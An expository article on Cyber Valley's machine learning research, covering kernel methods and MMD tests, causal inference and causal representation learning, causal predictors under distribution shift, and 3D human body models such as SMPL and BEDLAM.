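# Cyber Valley's research: kernel methods, causal inference, vision, robotics and reliable machine learning

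## The laboratories and kernel methods

Cyber Valley is a research consortium for machine learning, computer vision and robotics in Stuttgart and Tübingen, in southwestern Germany. The state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, both cities' universities and several companies launched it in December 2016. Much of its research takes place at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which has six departments. Bernhard Schölkopf directs Empirical Inference, Katherine Kuchenbecker directs Haptic Intelligence (the study of touch), and Moritz Hardt directs Social Foundations of Computation. Michael Black of Perceiving Systems is now an emeritus director and, according to Cyber Valley, a vice president at Epic Games. The other two departments are Physical Intelligence and Robotic Materials.

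Matthias Bethge and Matthias Hein are professors at the University of Tübingen. Bethge also co-directs the Tübingen AI Center, which has 25 research groups and is a joint venture of the university and the Max Planck institute. The University of Stuttgart also has Cyber Valley professorships, including one in virtual reality. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, part of a European network of machine learning laboratories, hosts Wieland Brendel's group on robust machine learning, as well as Maksym Andriushchenko's and Jonas Geiping's groups, which study the safety of language models. The Max Planck institute also lists these three groups as its own.

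Cyber Valley also funds groups for early-career scientists. It recruited the first group leaders in 2017, and they started work in 2018 with five years of funding. Many have since left for permanent chairs elsewhere. The three newest groups started in Stuttgart between October 2025 and January 2026 and work on soft robots, on machines that respond to human social behaviour, and on structures that change shape.

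These groups do not follow a common research plan, and Cyber Valley's stated mission is broad enough to cover almost any work on intelligent systems. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, companies may propose topics for its research fund, but the scientists decide which projects to take on. Many of the groups share an interest in reliability, so this interest comes from the researchers and from a weakness in the standard theory of machine learning.

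### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, an algorithm fits a function to examples whose correct answers are known. Suppose a farmer wants software that finds photographs that show a cow. Someone labels a few thousand photographs "cow" or "no cow" to serve as training data, and the algorithm adjusts the function until it reproduces most of the labels. The farmer then tries the function on other labelled photographs, the test data, to estimate how often it will be wrong on unlabelled ones.

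That estimate is only good if the new pictures resemble the old ones. The usual theory assumes that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such data i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Given i.i.d. data, they can prove how far the error on new examples may exceed the error on the training set. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, give a classic bound of this kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the chosen class,

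expected error ≤ training error + √( [h(ln(2m/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

Here m is the number of training examples, and h measures the flexibility of the class of functions as the largest number of points that the class can split into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three well-placed points but never for four, so for them h = 3. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.16 for 1,000 examples and about 0.02 for 100,000. A line that gets 5% of 100,000 training examples wrong will therefore, with 95% probability, get at most about 7% of new ones wrong. A function that maps people's names to their telephone numbers has no such guarantee, because it can fit the training data only if h is large, which makes the square root large too.

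Suppose nearly all the farmer's cows were photographed in green pastures, and one wanders onto a beach. The software may fail to recognize it, because grass was a good clue to "cow" in the training data and nothing in training kept the algorithm from relying on it. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" when a problem violates the i.i.d. assumption. The bound above does not cover distribution shift at any sample size.

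### The kernel trick

Schölkopf became known for his work on kernel methods, which were among the leading techniques of machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s. They address a limitation of algorithms that separate data with straight lines or flat planes. These algorithms are easy to run and analyse, but real classes seldom have straight borders. One remedy is to compute new features from the inputs, such as squares and products, and draw a flat border in the space of those features. But there are soon too many features to write down.

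A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and equals an inner product in some feature space. (The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) Take k(x, y) = (x·y)², with x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1). The inner product x·y is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5, so the kernel gives 25. The same number comes out the long way round, through the features (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²):

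- x becomes (1, 2√2, 4)
- y becomes (9, 3√2, 1)
- their inner product is 1·9 + 2√2·3√2 + 4·1 = 9 + 12 + 4 = 25

A plane in this feature space can correspond to a curve in the original space. For example, the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 corresponds to a plane whose equation uses only the first and third features.

The shortcut saves little with two inputs, but much more with larger ones. For a picture of 16 by 16 pixels, taking products of five pixels at a time gives about 9.5 billion distinct features, while computing the kernel (x·y)⁵ takes only 256 multiplications, a sum and a fifth power. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), corresponds to a feature space with infinitely many dimensions. Nobody has to construct this space, because it exists whenever the kernel is positive definite, which means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is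 never negative.

Kernel methods can also work with inputs that aren't lists of numbers. *Kernel methods in machine learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) describes kernels that compare strings by the substrings they share, which biologists have used to find genes in DNA and predict the function of proteins. According to the review, Boser and colleagues were the first to use kernels to turn a linear learning algorithm into a nonlinear one, in 1992. Schölkopf and colleagues then did the same for principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, and pointed out that the technique works for any algorithm that uses the data only through inner products.

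### Support vector machines

The best-known algorithm of this kind is the support vector machine. It finds the flat border that leaves the widest empty strip, or margin, between two classes. Each training example xᵢ has a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, depending on its class, and a vector w and an offset b define the border. The algorithm minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example. The margin is 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. If the classes overlap, the algorithm allows some points to violate the condition but adds a penalty for each violation.

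A wide margin matters because, in a space with a huge number of dimensions, flat borders with no margin requirement can fit almost any labelling, which makes the bound above useless. Borders with a wide margin are a far smaller class. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen explain that the flexibility of this class can be much lower than the number of dimensions, so learning can succeed where it would otherwise fail.

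A kernel can separate classes that a single cut on a line cannot, such as two positive points at −2 and 2 and a negative point at 0. The kernel k(x, y) = (xy)², whose only feature is x², maps the positive points to 4 and the negative point to 0, so the middle of the widest margin is at 2. The function x²/2 − 1 equals +1 at both positive points and −1 at the negative one. It changes sign at ±√2, so the single cut at x² = 2 corresponds to two cuts on the original line.

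In general the solution has the form

f(x) = sign( Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b ),

where the weights αᵢ come from a convex optimisation problem, one without false optima in which the search could get stuck. Most of the weights are often zero. The examples with nonzero weights lie on the edge of the margin or violate it. They are the support vectors, and they alone fix the border.

Schölkopf and colleagues later replaced the penalty constant with a number ν that is easier to interpret. It is an upper limit on the share of training examples that violate the margin and a lower limit on the share that become support vectors. They also built a version for unlabeled data, which draws a boundary around the region where most of the examples lie. It can flag a new input that looks unlike the training data, though a classifier won't necessarily get such an input wrong.

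### Comparing whole distributions

A kernel can also compare whole datasets. The kernel mean embedding represents a probability distribution P by the average of its examples in feature space, μ_P = E[k(x, ·)]. For a sample, this is the mean of the feature vectors. The kernel determines how much information about the distribution the embedding keeps. The kernel (xy)² keeps only the average of x², so a sample of nothing but 1s and a sample of nothing but −1s have the same embedding. With characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, two distributions have the same embedding only if they are identical (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*). Estimating the embedding is also easier than estimating the distribution itself, which is hard when the data have many dimensions.

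The distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, a group that included Schölkopf, used it to test whether two samples come from different distributions. Its square has a simple form:

MMD² = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity across the two.

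For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.80 within each sample (counting each point's similarity to itself) and 0.22 across them, so MMD² is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44 = 1.16. It is 0 for two identical samples. Two samples drawn from the same distribution always differ a little, so a test needs a threshold that MMD² would rarely exceed by chance. Gretton and colleagues derived two tests that hold for any distribution and a third that relies on how the statistic behaves in large samples.

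MMD can also be understood as a search, among all functions of limited size in the kernel's space, for the one whose average differs most between the samples. An earlier version, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008), explains that the set of functions has to be rich enough to reveal any difference between distributions, but small enough for the estimate to converge quickly as the samples grow.

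Engineers can use this to check directly for distribution shift by comparing the training data with incoming data. The test would detect the farmer's beach photographs if there were enough of them and the kernel were sensitive to backgrounds. But a large MMD shows only that the data has changed. The model may still perform well on the new data, and if it does not, the test does not provide a fix.

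The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, applies the same idea to dependence. Two variables are independent exactly when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. HSIC is the squared distance between the embeddings of the joint distribution and that product, and with suitable kernels it is zero only when the variables are independent. For example, if X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and Y = X², then Y depends entirely on X, yet their correlation is zero. With the kernels xx′ and yy′, HSIC is zero too. Changing the kernel for X to (xx′)² makes HSIC the squared covariance of X² and Y, which is (2/9)² ≈ 0.05. Researchers in causal inference use such independence tests to work out which of two variables is the cause.

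### What limits kernels, and where they survive

Most kernel algorithms work from a table of the similarities between all pairs of examples, which has n² entries for n examples. An ordinary computer can easily handle ten thousand examples, but a million need 10¹² entries, or eight terabytes at eight bytes each. Prediction can also be slow, because the time it takes grows with the number of support vectors. Some methods reduce these demands, including versions of MMD whose running time grows only in proportion to n, but they are approximations.

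The choice of kernel is the deeper problem. A Gaussian kernel with a very small σ treats every example as similar only to itself, and one with a very large σ treats all examples as nearly alike. At any σ, the kernel ignores which pixels in an image are neighbours. Hofmann and colleagues point out that scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the values of a Gaussian or polynomial kernel. The simplest kernel for text likewise counts words and ignores their order. Specialists designed better kernels by hand, for instance ones that compare small image patches first and then combine the results.

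Neural networks learn their features from the data, and the networks that took over image recognition are designed to combine information from neighbouring pixels. They also train on small batches of examples, without a table of all pairs, so they could benefit from the huge datasets and fast processors of the 2010s. This combination is probably the main reason they displaced kernels for images and text. Like kernel methods, they still rely on the i.i.d. assumption and can also fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

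Kernel theory remains an active field. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2026), for example, studies a procedure in kernel spaces that is related to the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. In practice, kernels are still used where data are scarce. Gaussian processes, which use a kernel to predict a value together with its uncertainty, are a common choice when each data point requires an expensive experiment. Kernels also remain important in statistical testing. The MMD paper by Gretton and colleagues has 4,759 citations in the Scopus database. Developers of image generators use MMD to measure how closely generated pictures match real ones, usually by running the pictures through a neural network first and applying the kernel to the resulting features.

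## Causal inference and learning causal variables from data

The farmer's software failed on the beach because it had learned to associate cows with grass. Causal inference goes beyond such associations and aims to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not raise it. Schölkopf's department has long argued that a model of causes should cope better with distribution shift than a model of correlations. Hardt's department, in the same institute, has tested that claim under demanding conditions.

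### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

PAᵢ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Xᵢ, and the noise Uᵢ for everything else that affects it. The sign := means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. The noise terms must be independent of each other, because dependence between them would point to a common cause missing from the model.

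Take weather stations with altitude A in kilometres and temperature T in degrees Celsius, and suppose that

- A := U_A
- T := 15 − 6A + U_T, where U_T averages zero.

An intervention is an outside change to a variable or to the mechanism that produces it. Moving every station to 2 km replaces the first equation with A := 2, and the average temperature becomes 3 degrees. Heating the air around every station to 20 degrees replaces the second equation with T := 20 and leaves the altitudes unchanged. By contrast, observing that a station is at 20 degrees suggests that it is at a low altitude. Both interventions are hard, meaning that they fix a variable's value. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but may leave the influence of the causes in place.

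The model can also be used to calculate what would have happened in a particular case. A station at 1 km that measures 10 degrees must have noise U_T = 1. If it had stood at 2 km with the same noise, it would have measured 15 − 12 + 1 = 4 degrees.

### Why causal models might survive distribution shift

The argument rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process that generates a set of variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others.

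Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The altitudes differ between the two countries, but the physical effect of altitude on temperature is nearly the same. A model that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore work in both countries, while one that predicts altitude from temperature may not. For example, suppose U_T has variance 1 in the equations above. Temperature falls by 6 degrees per kilometre of altitude in every region, but the best linear estimate of altitude from temperature depends on how much the altitudes vary. The estimate falls by 98 metres for each extra degree in a region where altitudes have a standard deviation of 0.2 km, and by 162 metres where the standard deviation is 1 km.

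Schölkopf and colleagues derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. Under this hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, a system that represents the mechanisms separately has to relearn only the ones that changed. A predictor that uses only the direct causes of its target needs no relearning as long as the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. That condition is an assumption that data from one environment cannot confirm.

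### Finding the direction from two variables

Using any of this requires knowing what causes what. Experiments are the surest way to find out, but they are often too expensive, unethical or impossible. With three or more variables, observational data can reveal some of the arrows in the causal graph, because different graphs can imply different patterns of independence. With only two variables, there is no third to hold fixed, so these patterns cannot show which one is the cause. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the function and noise term are unrestricted, a model in either direction can produce the same data.

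The way out is to restrict how the noise enters. An additive noise model has the form Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X. Data from such a model usually cannot come from an additive noise model in the opposite direction. This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Fit Y as a function of X and compute the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values.
2. Measure how strongly the residuals depend on X, for instance with HSIC.
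3. Do the same with X and Y swapped.
4. Choose the direction in which the dependence is weaker.

Suppose X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and Y is X² plus or minus 0.1 at random. Fitting Y from X leaves residuals of ±0.1 whatever X is. When fitting X from Y, the best prediction is always 0, because X is 0 when Y is near 0 and equally likely to be −1 or 1 when Y is near 1. The residual is therefore 0 when Y is near 0 and ±1 when Y is near 1. Its size depends on Y, so the procedure correctly picks X as the cause.

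The procedure fails when the function is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian. If X and N are independent standard Gaussians and Y = X + N, then X also equals Y/2 plus a residual that is independent of Y, so both directions fit equally well. The procedure also assumes that one variable causes the other, with no hidden common cause, no feedback and no data selection that creates a false link.

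To test this on real data, Mooij and colleagues assembled the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 100 pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. One variable in each pair is known to cause the other. Many pairs are related (several come from one dataset on the age and weight of abalones), so the researchers gave each dataset the same total weight. The original additive noise method got 63% right, with an uncertainty of 10 points, where guessing would get 50%. A rival family of methods had earlier reached about 80% on a smaller collection but did worse on this one. For some versions, adding a tiny amount of noise reduced accuracy to chance.

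These numbers are weak evidence. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, and some will do well by luck in a comparison that large. They estimated that an accuracy of 65% would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant, while their collection held the equivalent of 37. They recommended collecting more pairs before developing more methods.

Later methods have done better. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% accuracy on 99 of the pairs with a method that lets the size of the noise vary with the cause. This assumption is weaker than purely additive noise and probably more realistic. The paper also found that testing for independence identified the causal direction more accurately than comparing how well each model fitted the data. The method still gets nearly one pair in five wrong, and the benchmark contains no pairs like storks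 and births, where neither variable causes the other.

### Learning the variables themselves

So far the causal variables have been given, but a camera records only pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. In causal representation learning, researchers try to learn high-level causal variables from such raw data. They model an observation as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are hidden causal variables and G is an unknown function that turns them into, say, an image. When a finger moves and a cube falls, many pixels change but only a few hidden variables do. A system that recovered the hidden variables could apply the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis to them, which would make little sense for pixels.

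The difficulty is establishing identifiability, which means that the data and stated assumptions determine the hidden variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. Much early work took the simplest case, in which the hidden variables are independent, and tried to learn a "disentangled" representation in which each number tracks one variable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning such a representation from unlabeled i.i.d. data is impossible without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

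A rotation shows the idea. Let z₁ be the size of a cow and z₂ the brightness of the scene, both rescaled to be independent standard Gaussians. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Then u and v are also independent standard Gaussians. A program that draws pictures from size and brightness can be rewritten to draw the same pictures, equally often, from u and v. The pictures therefore give no reason to prefer one description to the other, even though each new variable mixes size with brightness. The theorem extends this beyond Gaussians. For any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, there are infinitely many ways to mix all of them into each new variable without changing their joint distribution.

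The proof leaves open whether the assumptions built into existing methods are right for realistic images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six leading methods on seven datasets, with six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. The datasets contained images of simple objects such as shapes, cars and toys. Factors such as position and size were known for these images, so the team could score how well each model disentangled them.

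The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random starting point. A bad setting often beat a good one because of a lucky starting point. Without labels, the team found no reliable way to identify the good runs. Settings that worked on one dataset and measure did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when both stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed.

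Locatello and colleagues also checked whether disentanglement helps with later tasks. They compared how accurately a classifier could recover the true factors from 100 labelled examples and from 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably mean that fewer examples were enough. This result is less conclusive than the others because few of the models were well disentangled.

### What restores identifiability

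Data from several environments can help distinguish the true variables from the mixed ones. Suppose a second set of pictures comes from a farm where the cows vary more in size, so that z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. Then u and v have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, and a learner that requires independence in both environments can reject them. The only rotations that meet this requirement are those by multiples of 90 degrees, which just swap the variables or flip their signs. This example illustrates the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, because the change affects only one true variable but both mixed ones.

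Theorists have proved many results of this kind, some using interventions on one hidden variable at a time and others using the order of frames in a video or extra labels. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), at Carnegie Mellon University and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, make weaker assumptions than most in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. Their interventions may be soft, may affect several variables at once, and may have unknown targets. Under a nonlinear model with additive Gaussian noise, they recover the whole causal graph, and each variable up to a mixture with some of its direct causes. However, the environments must differ in sufficiently many ways. For just two connected hidden variables, one of the conditions requires six environments.

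Researchers usually check such theorems on artificial data, where they know the true variables. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026), by a team from Montreal and Tübingen that included Wieland Brendel, casts doubt on these checks. The team built representations by hand instead of training them, so any wrong score had to come from the measure used. The most common measure pairs each true variable with a learned one and averages the correlations. When the true variables were strongly correlated, it gave scores of up to 0.97 to representations that mixed them. If height and weight nearly always rise together, for example, a mixture of the two correlates strongly with each.

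The same measure can also give pure noise an inflated score when there are many learned numbers and few samples. According to Joshi and colleagues, a random representation then scores on the order of √(2 ln m / n) for m numbers and n samples, or about 0.37 for 1,000 numbers and 100 samples. Another popular measure gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten variables. None of the measures Joshi and colleagues tested worked in every setting. Some published results may therefore overstate how well a method recovers the true variables, although the theorems are unaffected.

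### Do causal predictors do better in new conditions?

The methods above are worth the trouble only if causal knowledge pays off. The simplest case is a prediction task where the causes are already known. Let X₁ be a cause of Y, and X₂ an effect of Y:

- Y = X₁ + N₁
- X₂ = Y + N₂

X₁, N₁ and N₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor of Y is X₁, so its error is N₁ and its mean squared error is 1. The best linear predictor that uses both features is (X₁ + X₂)/2, so its error is (N₁ − N₂)/2 and its mean squared error is 0.5. Ignoring the effect, X₂, therefore doubles the mean squared error in the training conditions.

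If X₂ is higher by s in a new domain, perhaps because a measuring device has changed, the predictor that uses both features is off by a further s/2, and its mean squared error becomes 0.5 + s²/4. The causal predictor's error stays at 1, so it is more accurate only when s exceeds √2, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the noise in X₂. If the mechanism of Y changes instead, so that Y is higher by c for the same X₁, the causal predictor's error rises to 1 + c², while the other's rises only to 0.5 + c²/4 because X₂ also reflects the change.

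| Change in the new domain | Error using X₁ alone | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₂ shifted by 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| X₂ shifted by 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| X₂ shifted by 10 | 1 | 25.5 |
| Y shifted by 2 | 5 | 1.5 |

Nastl and Hardt studied which rows of this table resemble real life in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 prediction tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, such as different groups of people, so a model can be trained on some domains and tested on others. They consulted published research and a medical practitioner to sort the features by their causal relation to the target. When the target was diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as "arguably causal"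 because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.

The main comparison covered 42,000 trained models across 16 tasks. In every task, the models that used all features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and new ones. The drop in accuracy between domains was no smaller for models limited to causal features. In seven tasks, models that used only the clearly causal features often did little more than predict the most common answer. Five datasets had features that were clearly effects of the target, and adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in every case.

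The models limited to clearly causal features had few to use, only 4 of 23 in the income task and 5 of 7,491 in the task of predicting hospital deaths. But models given the broader "arguably causal" sets, with 15 and 1,445 features, did not beat models given every feature either. Algorithms designed to find stable relationships across domains did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tested 500 random subsets of features for each task, to check whether mistakes in sorting the features had determined the outcome. Only one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly, had subsets that clearly beat the full set. All of these left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause.

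Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theory. By the relevant theorem, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error when outside interventions may shift the features by any amount. In the example above, the worst-case error is 1 for the causal predictor and infinite for the other. The theorem does not cover the average error over the moderate shifts that are common in practice. If s varies across domains and s² averages 1, the predictor with both features has an average error of 0.75 and is still the better choice.

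The theorem also requires that the data include all direct causes of the target and that the target's mechanism stay the same across domains. Both conditions are doubtful for social data. Nastl and Hardt point to research in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but much less in California. They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor in one domain is the best in all of them.

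The evidence favours using all the features for ordinary tabular data. Causal predictors make more sense where a large shift in some feature is likely and a single bad failure would do serious harm. Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks in which causal methods may still prove useful, one of them predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. They argue that supporters of causal methods should now provide real benchmarks on which these methods perform better.

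### Causal assumptions in language model benchmarks

Causal models can also help researchers plan and interpret experiments, even if causal predictors are no more accurate than other predictors. In *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) propose using causal models this way in tests of reasoning in language models. A language model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and its score is then a poor guide to how it will do on other questions. The claim that a model answers correctly for the right reasons is causal, so they want benchmark designers to draw the causal graph they assume.

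They offer three templates. In confounding, a known third factor influences both variables. In mediation, part of an effect passes through a third variable, such as the wording of a prompt, which comes between the underlying problem and the answer. In a spurious correlation, two variables are correlated because of an outside factor that is usually unknown. They think the graph can be imperfect as long as it fits the data and opens the assumptions to challenge. Their position paper mostly reinterprets earlier experiments, so it does not yet show that benchmarks designed this way are better.

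One of these experiments concerned multiplication. Razeghi and colleagues had found in 2022 that language models did better on questions whose numbers were common in their training data. In one graph, this frequency is a confounder that influences both the choice of numbers in the test and the model's accuracy. A team that picked its numbers uniformly and never looked at the training data would still find that accuracy depends on the numbers, even though the rules of arithmetic are the same for all of them, and might conclude that some numbers are more "difficult".

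Leeb and colleagues add a more cautious graph, in which frequency and accuracy are correlated only because of some unknown common cause. The original experiments cannot rule this out, since they measured only a correlation. Researchers could test it with an intervention, by changing how often certain numbers appear in the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its accuracy on those numbers changes.

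## Human body models, robot learning and the sense of touch

Researchers in causal representation learning try to discover the variables behind an image. For pictures of people, Michael Black's department chose body shape and pose as the variables in advance. Its Skinned Multi-Person Linear model, *SMPL* (Loper, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015), turns these variables into a 3D surface. *SOMA* (Saito, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, calls SMPL the de facto standard for estimating poses and generating motion.

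### How SMPL builds a body

SMPL takes two short lists of numbers. The list β describes the body's shape, usually in ten numbers. The list θ describes its pose in 72: three for the rotation at each of 23 joints and three for the orientation of the whole body. The model then computes

M(β, θ) = W( T + B_S(β) + B_P(θ), J(β), θ ).

- T is the template, an average body in a rest pose, as a mesh of 6,890 points.
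- B_S(β) shifts these points to fit the person's shape.
- B_P(θ) shifts them again to correct for the pose.
- J(β) gives the positions of the joints.
- W is the skinning function, which rotates the body parts around the joints.
- M(β, θ) is the finished mesh.

The shape offsets B_S(β) are a weighted sum of the main directions in which body shapes vary, with the numbers in β as weights. Loper and colleagues found these directions by applying principal component analysis to scans of 1,700 men and 2,100 women. J(β) then places each joint at a weighted average of points on the reshaped surface, so the skeleton changes with the body's proportions.

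Skinning uses fixed blend weights to average the positions that up to four nearby body parts would give each point on the body's surface. This averaging distorts the surface near joints. For example, a point 4 cm from the centre of the elbow might follow the upper arm and the forearm equally. When the forearm turns by 90 degrees, the upper arm would leave the point at (0, 4) and the forearm would carry it to (4, 0). The average is (2, 2), only 2.8 cm from the centre, so the elbow caves in.

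The pose offsets B_P(θ) compensate for this before skinning. If they moved the point out to 5.7 cm, skinning would bring it back to 4 cm. The offsets are zero in the rest pose, and SMPL computes them from the 207 entries of the joints' rotation matrices (nine per joint). The team learned them from 1,786 scans of 40 people in many poses. The offsets do not depend on β, so a heavy and a slim person get the same correction for a bent elbow.

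Loper and colleagues tested SMPL on 120 scans of six other people. It was more accurate on average than BlendSCAPE, a more complicated model trained on the same data, though only by about half a millimetre. Skinning without the pose offsets did much worse. SMPL's practical advantage was that, unlike BlendSCAPE, it ran in ordinary animation software and game engines.

### From a photograph to a body

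SMPL needs a separate method to find a body in a picture. Since 2018, when a network called HMR appeared, researchers have usually trained a neural network to predict β, θ and the camera's position from an image of one person. SMPL turns these predictions into a mesh, and the training procedure compares the mesh and its joints with the correct ones. Every step is differentiable, so the procedure can calculate how to adjust the network to reduce the error.

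A single picture does not determine a person's height or pose. An object's height in pixels is proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera, so a person who is 1.6 m tall and 4 m away looks as tall as one who is 1.8 m tall and 4.5 m away. Similarly, a 30 cm forearm that looks 26 cm long may point 30 degrees towards the camera or 30 degrees away from it, and the two possible positions of the hand are 30 cm apart. If a table hides the legs, many more poses fit the picture.

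In such cases, networks usually predict poses that were common in training. One that minimises squared error may also predict the average of the two possible forearm positions, which is wrong in both cases. Probabilistic methods return several candidates instead. *CQF-HMR* (2026), for instance, transforms a randomly drawn pose into a body that fits the image, so different starting poses can produce different bodies.

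The standard measure of accuracy is the average distance between predicted and true joints after the two bodies are shifted so that their pelvises coincide. A network can therefore place a person a metre too far away without penalty. The joint errors below use this measure unless otherwise noted.

### Training on synthetic people

Good training data are scarce because nobody can measure a body's 3D shape and pose directly from an ordinary photograph. Researchers had often fitted SMPL to photographs and used the results as labels, but networks trained on them reproduced the fitting method's errors, such as a tendency to bend the knees. In *BEDLAM*, Black, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead rendered artificial people whose exact shape and pose they knew. They combined 271 body shapes, 2,311 recorded motions and 111 outfits, with simulated cloth that moved with the body. The dataset has about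 380,000 images.

The same network, CLIFF, was trained once on real images and once on synthetic ones from BEDLAM and an older dataset. On 3DPW, a benchmark of real videos filmed outside the laboratory, the joint error was 73.9 mm with real training images and 72.0 mm with synthetic ones. On RICH, which has more varied camera angles, the errors were 90.0 mm and 84.5 mm. Synthetic images were therefore good enough to replace real ones, at least for this step.

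However, Black and colleagues started from a network already trained to find joints in real 2D images. In a separate comparison on 3DPW, such a network had an error of 73.0 mm, compared with 97.8 mm for one trained from scratch. Real images still improved accuracy, but they needed only 2D labels, which people can add by hand.

The first BEDLAM used a narrow range of camera lenses, and most of its cameras stood still. That made ordinary phone videos a case of distribution shift. Tesch, Becherini and colleagues (2025), in *BEDLAM2.0*, added lenses from wide-angle to long telephoto, moving cameras, shoes, better hair and more large bodies. They trained a more recent network, CameraHMR, on each dataset and measured the joint error in millimetres on three sets of real videos:

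| Training data | 3DPW | EMDB | RICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEDLAM | 68.0 | 88.7 | 75.2 |
| BEDLAM2.0 | 64.8 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Both | 65.2 | 75.5 | 68.0 |

The error fell by 16% on EMDB and 5% on 3DPW. The team changed cameras, bodies, clothes and scenes at the same time, so the table cannot show which change helped most.

The team removed motions from the old dataset in which people climbed stairs that were not there. This made the data more realistic, but networks that estimate motion from video then did worse on real stairs. Neither the old dataset nor the new one includes children, amputees or people who walk with a cane, so errors for these groups could be larger than those measured on the benchmarks.

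### The newest methods and the licences

Later methods have reduced the error further. *Fast and Accurate Body Estimation in Pixels, World Space and Scenes* (Cao, November 2026) presents FAB, a personal project from outside Cyber Valley. FAB predicts hundreds of points on and in the body, then fits SMPL to them. Its standard version has a joint error of 53.1 mm on 3DPW and processes 39 images a second on one consumer graphics card. Under the same conditions, Cao measured 55.1 mm for SAM 3D Body, the older system FAB learned from. A larger version of FAB reached 52.7 mm but needed a very slow conversion step.

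These figures are not directly comparable with the 72.0 mm from 2023, because FAB also trained on 3DPW's own training videos. The BEDLAM network's error was 66.9 mm when it also trained on those videos, so the improvement over three years is closer to 14 mm than to 19 mm. FAB's training data also includes BEDLAM.

Placing the body in the scene remains much harder. On videos from RICH, Cao used a measure that also counts errors in a person's path through the scene. FAB's error was 77 mm when given the correct box around each person, but 132 mm when it had to find the person itself. *CADENCE* (2026), another November method, is also weakest at depth and placement rather than limb angles.

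SMPL now has competitors. In *MHR*, a paper from Meta, Ferguson, Osman and colleagues (2025) object that SMPL derives joint positions from the body's surface, which ties the skeleton to the soft tissue around it. Their model, also called MHR, controls bone lengths and body surface separately. Saito and colleagues built a common format that connects SMPL, MHR and other models, so developers can switch between them without retraining everything.

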